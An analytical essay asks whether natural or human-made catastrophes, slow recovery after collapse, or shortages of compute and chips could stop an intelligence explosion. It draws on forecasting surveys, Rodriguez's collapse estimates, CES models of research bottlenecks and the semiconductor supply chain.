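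Ord's numbers are personal judgements, not survey results. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". They also cover only existential catastrophes, though a much less severe catastrophe could halt AI research. A war that killed a billion people and set technology back fifty years would not count as existential if civilisation recovered, so his figure for nuclear war is best treated as a lower bound on the chance that such a war halts AI research.

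Other natural disasters add little risk over a few years or decades. Ord's estimates for the century are about 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcanic eruption and 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet. An eruption could cut sunlight and ruin harvests for several years, stopping AI research without threatening the species. But eruptions of the largest class seem to occur about once in 17,000 years, which gives a 0.03 per cent chance of one in five years.

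Extreme solar storms are more frequent. The Carrington event of 1859 disrupted telegraphs around the world, and a storm of that strength today might destroy large transformers that take a year or more to replace. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley estimated a 12 per cent chance of another within a decade, while in 2019 David Moriña and colleagues put the chance below 2 per cent. The danger to AI research is lower than either figure, because the damage would probably be uneven and developers could move work to regions that still had power.

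### Why superforecasters and experts disagree

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert in the XPT as a whole gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. These totals include disasters caused by AI.

Experts and superforecasters disagree more about nuclear weapons when the event in question is more severe. Superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and experts gave 4.5 per cent, although only four experts answered. The experts' figure was double the superforecasters' for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, and more than seven times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter, the cooling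 that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight, than about the chance of conflict. Nobody has tested the models of nuclear winter, and some participants suspected that campaigners for disarmament had shaped them. The 2024 survey doesn't fit the pattern of growing disagreement well, because its experts gave five times the superforecasters' figure for a threshold of only 10 million deaths.

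The groups also had no agreed starting point. Most XPT forecasters put the historical rate of nuclear catastrophes at zero, but some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and one team found that such choices could change an estimate tenfold. People with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to the Cold War's near misses. Recruitment also mattered, because the organisers found some of their biology experts through groups that work on existential risk, whose members presumably worry about it more than most biologists do.

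Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed its views after four months of discussion, even with rewards for persuasive reasoning. They think this makes sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

Forecasters' track records have not settled the matter either. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had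 given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Underestimating AI progress affects estimates of whether a catastrophe comes first, because someone who expects AI to arrive later allows more time for a catastrophe, even if they think catastrophes are rare.

### How the arrival date changes the answer

If the yearly hazard is h and AI+ is n years away, the chance of at least one disaster before it arrives is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. With a hazard of 1 per cent, that is about 5 per cent over five years and 60 per cent over ninety. Chalmers was writing ninety years before 2100, so on his timescale a hazard of this size would have meant a serious chance of disaster coming before the singularity. The table converts the main estimates in the same way, assuming each hazard stays constant.

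| Event | Source of estimate | Per year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Experts, 2024 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 5% | 20% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | Experts, 2022 | 0.11% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |
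| Any cause kills a tenth of humanity | Experts, 2022 | 0.29% | 1.4% | 6% | 23% |
| Any cause kills a tenth of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.12% | 0.6% | 2% | 10% |
| Natural disease kills 1% of humanity | Historical rate | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% | 24% |
| Illustration | None | 1% | 5% | 18% | 60% |

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of two to five, but most estimates change by a factor of more than fifteen between a 5-year and a 90-year window. If AI+ is five years away, the surveys of both groups imply a chance of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 per cent that a disaster on the necessary scale comes first. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, which need not be AI+, is sooner still, in March 2028. Even at a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance of such a disaster by then is only about 1.3 per cent.

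Nobody knows when AI+ will arrive, so an estimate of the chance that a catastrophe comes first has to average over the possible dates. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI+ arrives in five years and a 20 per cent chance that it takes fifty. If the hazard is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 4.9 per cent over five years and 39.5 per cent over fifty. The weighted average is 0.8 × 4.9 + 0.2 × 39.5, or about 12 per cent, and two thirds of that comes from the less likely, later date. The chance that a catastrophe comes first can therefore be appreciable even for people who are confident that AI+ is near, because they may be wrong about the date.

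In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) argued that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important topic than the singularity. Chalmers answered that one topic's importance does not make another unimportant. If a singularity had even a 1 per cent chance of occurring within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave millions free for the environment. The exchange is about priorities, and a disaster can deserve more attention than the singularity without being likely to prevent it. Environmental damage builds up over decades. It could weaken societies or lead them into war during a ninety-year wait, but it is unlikely to stop AI research everywhere by 2030.

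### Whether AI raises the risk as it advances

If AI itself makes disasters more likely, the annual risk of one is probably not constant. The risk would be greatest in the last years before an intelligence explosion, when AI is most capable, and an average over the century would understate it. For example, if the risk is 0.5 per cent a year for three years and then 3 per cent a year for two, the chance of a disaster in those five years is 7.3 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent if the risk stays at 0.5 per cent a year.

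Biology is the area with the most evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts put the risk at 1.25 per cent. They thought it would fall to 0.4 per cent if AI companies blocked attempts to evade their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and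 orders.

Doing well on a written test may not carry over to laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Among those with only internet access, 6.6 per cent finished the three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also had AI models from mid-2025, a difference that chance could explain. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the group with AI would finish. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found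 that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about those of late 2026. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, based partly on interviews with 21 specialists in late 2025, describes language models as performing at expert level in biological domains. But all these outbreak forecasts concern events much smaller than COVID-19, which did not stop AI research. If AI made outbreaks that kill 100,000 people five times as likely, it would not necessarily do the same for outbreaks that kill 800 million.

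Great-power tension could make the risk peak more sharply. Bunn lists several reasons a leader might use nuclear weapons first, including the belief that an adversary is about to acquire dangerous capabilities. A government that expected a rival to build superintelligence could reason the same way, and its motive would strengthen as the rival got closer, though this is so far a conjecture about how leaders would think. A conventional attack on data centres, or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might also interrupt AI development without a nuclear exchange.

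Cyberattacks are less likely to stop research for years by themselves, because operators can usually restore software and power much sooner. They would be more dangerous if they disabled a nuclear warning system or fed it false data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) warns that the barriers to building AI into nuclear command and communications are falling fast. That matters because the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* thought nuclear escalation would most likely come from an accident or a response to a false alarm.

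### Prinz's argument from simulation

Jesse Prinz argues that a catastrophe is predictable from Bostrom's simulation argument, without data about wars or diseases. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they will probably run many simulations of worlds like this one, and simulated people will far outnumber unsimulated ones. People who cannot tell which kind they are should then conclude that they are probably simulated. Prinz adds that the simulators would probably destroy this world before it reached AI++ and threatened them.

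Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument, but he replies to Prinz that the makers of simulations would leave most of them unwatched and so have little to fear from them. He expects superintelligent scientists to run millions of simulated universes at once, much as researchers today leave programs running overnight, and to look only at the statistics once the simulations finish.

His reply works if the makers would end a simulation out of fear, but not if they would end it to save computing power. Bostrom's original 2003 paper on the simulation argument pointed out that a simulated civilisation might need too much computing power once it became posthuman, and that its makers would then probably end the simulation. An unwatched simulation uses as much computing power as a watched one, and an automatic limit could shut it down without anyone looking. But makers who wanted statistics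 about intelligence explosions would have to let some of them happen.

Even if Prinz is right, his argument cannot show that intelligence explosions never occur, because it requires at least one to have already produced the superintelligent makers of simulations. It also gives no hazard rate, because nobody can estimate how often such makers end their simulations, or at what stage.

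## Would AI research resume after a collapse?

A catastrophe before AI+ blocks an intelligence explosion only if nobody ever resumes AI research. Most disasters would leave people who could resume it, and how long they would need depends on what the disaster destroyed. The table's figures for the collapse of industrial civilisation come from the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. The shorter delays are rough judgements, based mostly on how long similar projects have taken.

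| What the disaster destroys | What AI research would need | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Some cities and data centres | New buildings, and chips from surviving factories | Months to 3 years |
| The main chip-making region | New chip factories and trained staff | 3 to 10 years |
| That region and the firms that equip it | A new supply chain for chip-making machines | 10 to 30 years |
| Industrial civilisation | Farming, fuel, metals, chemistry and science, then chips | 100 to 3,700 years, or pessimistically up to 33,000 |
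| Humanity | People, or machines able to replace them | Permanent |

### Cities, data centres and chip factories

Cities can recover quickly when the rest of the country survives. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima, but within days a bank had reopened and some trains were running. The philosopher William MacAskill gives estimates of 255,000 to 343,000 for the city's population before the bombing, and 357,000 for 1955, in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He adds that large areas stayed in ruins for years, and that the bank had to trust customers about their balances because its records had burned.

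Data centres take less time to replace than cities. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out a very large one inside an old factory in Memphis in 122 days. A developer that lost its data centres but could still buy chips might resume work within a year or two, if copies of its models and code survived elsewhere.

Chips are much harder to replace if the factories that make them are gone. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. It prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. The factories also need light-sensitive coatings that come mostly from Japan.

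If a war destroyed TSMC's Taiwanese factories but spared its suppliers, recovery might take three to ten years. TSMC started building a factory in Arizona in 2021. A shortage of skilled workers caused delays, and the company brought in technicians from Taiwan, but the factory was producing chips in volume by the end of 2024. Replacing all the lost capacity would take longer than building one factory, because the new factories would need EUV machines and ASML sold only 44 of them in 2024.

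If ASML and its suppliers were lost too, engineers would have to relearn a process that took ASML about two decades to develop. Written records would help less than one might expect. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons agency found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material it had produced in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. Relearning how to make it cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed a warhead programme by at least a year, even though US industry was intact. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the right light but had not yet made working chips. That team included former ASML engineers and had ASML parts to study, which survivors of a war might lack.

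AI research could restart before anyone rebuilt EUV lithography, though. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, and TSMC made both the V100 and its successor, the A100, with older machines. Developers who had only such chips would need many more of them and more electricity to do the same computation, which would slow their research but not stop it.

### Who would survive, and how long recovery would take

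The collapse of industrial civilisation would be a far greater setback. In a 2020 study of whether such a collapse would soon wipe out humanity, Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, for more than six months. She considers catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people, the last of which would leave about 800,000 alive. In each case she thinks extinction within a generation is unlikely. Survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm and fish, and at least a billion people are already subsistence farmers. She thinks the chance of extinction would pass 50 per cent only if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

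Rodriguez's argument relies on survivors being scattered. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes the groups' fates are independent, but a new disease or worldwide harvest failure would hit many at once. With eight groups of a million, each still facing a 99 per cent risk, the chance of extinction is 92 per cent. She finds it implausible that a group of a million people would be so vulnerable.

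Rebuilding after a collapse would be harder than surviving it. Rodriguez estimated how long survivors would take to regain modern technology in a draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She expected farming to return within years if the climate allowed it. For industry, she started from 10,000 years, her guess at how long farming societies typically take to industrialise. She then judged that survivors would advance 3 to 90 times as fast because of what they would inherit, which gives 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution came unusually early by luck, the starting point is 90,000 years and the range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

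These ranges depend heavily on a guess about institutions and values. The figure of 3 to 90 is the product of five factors: physical resources (0.5 to 1.5), knowledge (1.1 to 2), population growth (1.1 to 3), institutions and values (5 to 10) and possible hostility to technology (0.9 to 1). The institutions and values factor is by far the largest, and Rodriguez calls her view of it very speculative. Without it, her main range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

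MacAskill also thinks recovery is likely. In its summary of his chapter on collapse, the video series A Happier World notes that a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people would leave 80 million, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. But the survivors would still have tools, buildings and libraries, and might regain today's technology within centuries. The series also cites the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and half of Europeans but did little harm to Europe's technological development. Rome is less encouraging, because the city did not regain its ancient peak of about a million people until the 1930s. In both cases, the damage was regional and there was no modern industry to rebuild.

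In 80,000 Hours' interview collection *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Toby Ord says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent and others at about 10 per cent. He finds the low figure hard to believe for civilisation itself, which arose independently more than five times. Industrialisation happened only once, but this is weaker evidence of rarity than it seems because, as Rodriguez observes, the world was already so connected by the eighteenth century that British methods spread before anyone else could develop their own.

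### Coal, food and population

Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with simple equipment, and much of the world's most accessible fuel has since gone. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, discusses the problem in an Aeon essay excerpted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*. He doubts that a society without cheap coal could have tested the first steam engines, which were wasteful. He also argues that industry can hardly reach the temperatures it needs without burning something, although the fuel could be charcoal, which Brazilian ironworks still use.

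Dartnell told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that people had used up the easily accessible oil, but that a lot of coal remained close to the surface in countries such as China and Russia. According to MacAskill's notes, the world's surface coal held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, while people used about 7,400 exajoules of fossil energy between 1800 and 1980. That is roughly enough coal to redevelop the technology of 1980 once, if survivors could reach and transport it, though mining has continued since 2010. Metals are less of a worry, because survivors could melt down metal from ruined cities.

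A second collapse would leave less fuel for a third attempt. Rodriguez thinks natural resources might support one recovery or even a few, but is much less sure about many. MacAskill adds a statistical reason for concern. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that societies at today's level of technology have a 1 per cent risk of collapse per century, and a 10 per cent chance that the risk is 40 per cent. The overall risk is then about 5 per cent per century. A collapse would make the higher figure much more credible, raising the estimated risk of another collapse after recovery to about 33 per cent. A model that assumes constant rates across repeated attempts leaves out both the loss of fuel and this increase in estimated risk.

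Nuclear war could cause a collapse through famine. A nuclear winter would last for years if the smoke rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. Assuming that international food trade stopped, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues found that the largest war they simulated would cut global maize production by about 80 per cent, and that production would take 7 to 12 years to recover.

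Researchers disagree mainly about the amount of smoke. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. In a 2025 review, the US National Academies stressed how uncertain every step remains, from the amount of material that would burn to the height the smoke would reach.

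Even if four fifths of humanity died, about 1.6 billion people would be left, more than were alive in 1850. Some countries might also keep much of their industry. Australia grows about six times as many calories as its people eat, and New Zealand about four times. But neither makes advanced chips, so AI research there would depend on old hardware for decades.

Population might not recover after a collapse. Rodriguez calculates in the 80,000 Hours collection that regrowth after a loss of 90 per cent of people would take about a century at the 1960s growth rate of about 2.2 per cent a year. But the essay *Irrecoverable collapse*, drawing on work by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, argues that nothing guarantees such growth and that technological progress depends on population. If survivors kept today's preference for small families, there might be too few people to sustain a chip industry, which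 needs thousands of specialists and a large market.

### What survivors would know about AI

Small populations tend to lose skills because most pupils are slightly worse than their teacher, and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for it. Rodriguez cites islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Having examples to copy does not always help, since Europeans forgot how to build with concrete while the Pantheon still stood.

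Survivors would have far more books than the Romans left. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world, some 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Dartnell objects that library books explain how people do things now, but not the intermediate steps that a society starting from nothing would need.

The main lessons of AI research would be easier to preserve than the craft of making chips. Developers train a large neural network to predict text, using as much data and computing power as they can get, and then reward it for solving problems. Researchers took from the 1950s to the 2010s to find out how well such networks could work, and spent much of that time on programs built from hand-written rules. Survivors who knew that this method worked could skip most of that search. Some of the details would probably last, too.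 In 2020 the software company GitHub stored a copy of its users' public code in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, on film designed to last 1,000 years. By then Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The Soviet atomic bomb shows how much such knowledge can help. Extensive espionage helped the Soviet Union test its first bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, but the country also had factories, mines and physicists. Knowing how to train a neural network is useless to people who cannot yet make a transistor. After the loss of a chip-making region, surviving code and researchers would preserve most of the progress in AI. After a full collapse, they might shorten a recovery of several centuries by a few decades.

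A reader's comment on Rodriguez's 2020 study raises the possibility that survivors could restart an advanced AI system built before the collapse. They would need its stored files, enough working chips and power. Most of the hardware would probably fail within decades. A smaller model on a laptop could be useful sooner, as a tutor in farming or chemistry.

### Would survivors try again?

People who blamed technology for the disaster might not want to rebuild it. Rodriguez doubts that this would prevent recovery, because every surviving group would have to refuse for centuries despite the benefits. Enforcing a worldwide refusal would take weapons and surveillance that only an advanced society could have. She notes that 26 countries have banned genetically modified foods, but finds it hard to think of any technology banned worldwide.

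Giving up AI alone would be easier, since a society could have tractors, antibiotics and even computers without it. The motive would be strongest if an AI system had caused the disaster. But everyone capable of building AI would have to reject it. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, has never built nuclear weapons, but nine other countries have them. The rivalries that drive AI development would probably still exist after a setback of ten years, while after a thousand years the disaster might be a legend by the time anyone could build a computer. In a comment on the Happier World summary, the researcher Haydn Belfield says that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. Those systems would also determine whether anyone tried again to build advanced AI.

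A disaster could block an intelligence explosion by killing everyone, or by leaving survivors who never rebuild industry or never return to AI. Human extinction would be enough today, because AI systems still rely on people to run power stations and chip factories. Rodriguez estimated a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance that survivors would regain modern technology before natural causes wiped them out, but she excluded further disasters that the survivors might cause. She has since become somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

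## Could a shortage of chips or money stop it?

AI research could also stall in a world at peace, if developers could not get enough chips or could not pay for them.

AI research needs compute, the processing power that chips supply, both to run the AI systems that do part of the research and to run the experiments that test ideas. A typical experiment trains a model, often a small one, with one thing changed to see whether the change helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90 per cent went to experiments, meaning any training that did not directly produce a public model.

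Automated AI researchers used little of this compute at first, but their share is growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. By mid-August, those agents were contributing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, according to OpenAI's September report.

A developer can double its staff of AI researchers by running twice as many copies, but this doesn't increase the number of experiments its chips can run. If a laboratory's chips can test ten ideas a week, it gets ten results a week whether it has fifty researchers or a thousand. The larger staff can pick better ideas and design better tests, so it will probably learn more from those ten results. Disagreements about compute bottlenecks are mostly about how much more a larger staff would learn.

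### The model behind the bottleneck argument

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a formula called a CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output per year, K is compute, L is research labour (human or artificial) and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If the price of labour rises by 1 per cent relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent.

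To see what happens when compute is scarce, fix K at 1, set α to 0.5 and let L grow from a starting level of 1. Output starts at 1 whatever the value of ρ, and the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and L^ρ is 1/L, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, so Y approaches 0.5^(−1) = 2. Research could therefore never go more than twice as fast as at the start, however many AI researchers the laboratory ran. If σ is 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the cap is 0.5^(−4) = 16 times the starting speed. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and L^ρ grows without limit, so there is no cap. There is also no cap when σ is exactly 1, but output then rises only with the square root of labour.

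| Research labour, compared with the start | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.8 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No cap | No cap |

The caps also depend heavily on α. With σ at 0.8, the cap is about 5 if α is two thirds and 256 if α is a quarter. A laboratory short of good researchers today therefore has far more to gain from AI researchers than a laboratory short of chips does.

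A cap on research output limits how fast software improves, but not how much it can improve given enough time. Suppose a constant research effort improves software by the same absolute amount every year, and the first year's work doubles its quality. The next doubling takes two years and the one after that four, so a hundredfold improvement takes 99 years. If AI researchers raise output sixteenfold and no further, the same improvement takes just over six years. Progress in this example never becomes explosive, because each doubling still takes twice as long as the one before. But Chalmers allowed decades for each step after human-level AI, so six years is well within his limit if a hundredfold improvement is enough for a step.

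*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) reached a similar result before language models made the subject practical. Bostrom had described the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Benthall pointed out that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth approaches a steady rate and there is no explosion. He thought recalcitrance might well rise, because a system that rewrites its own code still cannot compute faster than its hardware allows and must gather new data from the outside world. He called this "not a decisive argument". The hardware limit has turned out to be a long way off, at least for training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms alone cut the cost of training a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) by a factor of 700 in seven years.

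### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that as computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the laboratories shifted their spending from people to chips, which suggests that chips can do some of the work of people. They estimated σ at 2.58, far above the level at which a cap disappears.

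They then tried a second version of their model. Tests on a small AI model may not predict how a large one will behave, so researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments a laboratory could afford, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

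Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data had only 27 observations, and the headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff. The companies' research compute was unknown, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training compute. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, although the two figures may not count the same things. The assumption most weakens the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by definition. Whitfill and Wu warn that this result could be badly wrong.

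Limited compute can prevent an explosion even without a hard cap. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the middle case, where σ is 1. They estimate that when all inputs grow by the same proportion, compute accounts for about two thirds of the resulting growth in research output. Adding AI researchers increases only labour, so the returns are about a third of what they would be otherwise. That puts them below 1, the threshold for each round of improvement to lead to a faster one. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question by giving research teams compute budgets of random size and comparing their progress.

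Tom Davidson makes the fullest case against the bottleneck argument, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics had used estimates of σ from other industries, such as 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would cap AI research at five or six times its present speed. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. And estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, probably because firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Fast AI systems might reorganise in weeks.

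Davidson also finds the implied caps hard to believe. An unlimited staff could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient, which would allow more experiments on the same chips. He thinks a cap below 10 is implausible and that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which makes the cap at least 32 if α is 0.5. He answers the near-frontier version of the argument by noting that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell over ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, because laboratories hired many more researchers during the same period. Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could, within a year, have the same effect as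 a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### Evidence from 2026

One of Davidson's claims can now be tested. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems and 24 human experts chose experiments on eight research problems. Each participant only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The AI advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

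This is direct evidence that thinking can replace some computation. But the tasks were small and gave quick feedback, unlike a months-long training run. The systems' final scores also did not accelerate when the compute they used was ignored. The saving is in time on the same chip, and Jaffe and Sherburn caution that a system with twice the efficiency cannot necessarily do as well with half as many chips.

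OpenAI's figures are consistent with either side of the debate. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as use of coding agents grew, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Using AI for research is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August, and Udinmwen reports that by November the heaviest users were running up bills of $23,000 a day.

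With a fixed stock of chips, a developer can run more AI researchers only if each one uses less compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models this limit and finds that AI progress becomes self-sustaining in 49 per cent of simulations. AI systems seem to be learning new research tasks quickly enough for this, but efficiency may not be improving quickly enough. The central estimate of returns for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and including it would presumably lower the share of simulations in which progress becomes self-sustaining.

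Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favourable estimate. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring that Claude made them four times as productive. This comes to 9 per cent for each of the 16 points that Claude had gained since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high. They also think the true figure has been rising. Their calculation holds the supply of chips constant, but in practice a developer with a better model can earn more money and buy more chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as both "an enormous moneymaker" for Anthropic and the tool that is speeding up AI research.

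A shortage of compute could thus prevent a runaway acceleration in software while the stock of chips stays fixed, but this evidence doesn't suggest that it would stop progress. Whether it could delay AI++ by many years depends on how long the stock stays fixed.

### Where the chips come from

The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Demand is growing too, and manufacturers cannot keep up with it at several stages of production.

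The processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan would sit idle most of the time without fast access to data, so manufacturers mount each one next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this in Taiwan too, and in 2025 even the processors it made for Nvidia in Arizona had to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. The memory comes from only three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. By late 2025 they had moved so much production to AI that ordinary memory for phones and laptops was becoming scarce and expensive, and the shortages persisted a year later. The International Energy Agency lists packaging, memory and power equipment among the constraints on data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

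These shortages limit growth but don't reverse it. A new memory or packaging plant takes roughly two to three years to build, and high prices give companies a strong reason to build one. Developers can also get more out of each chip. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, announces the first measured results from Jalapeño, a chip designed for the company's own workloads. But custom chips still have to be manufactured, packaged and supplied with memory, so they do little to reduce the industry's dependence on Taiwan.

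### A blockade or war over Taiwan

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips without damaging any factories. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and generates close to half its electricity from natural gas. Mark Cancian and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran 26 war games of a blockade for *Lights Out?* (2025) and found that the island would run out of gas in about ten days. Chip factories need steady power, so production would fall soon afterwards even if ships could still carry finished chips out.

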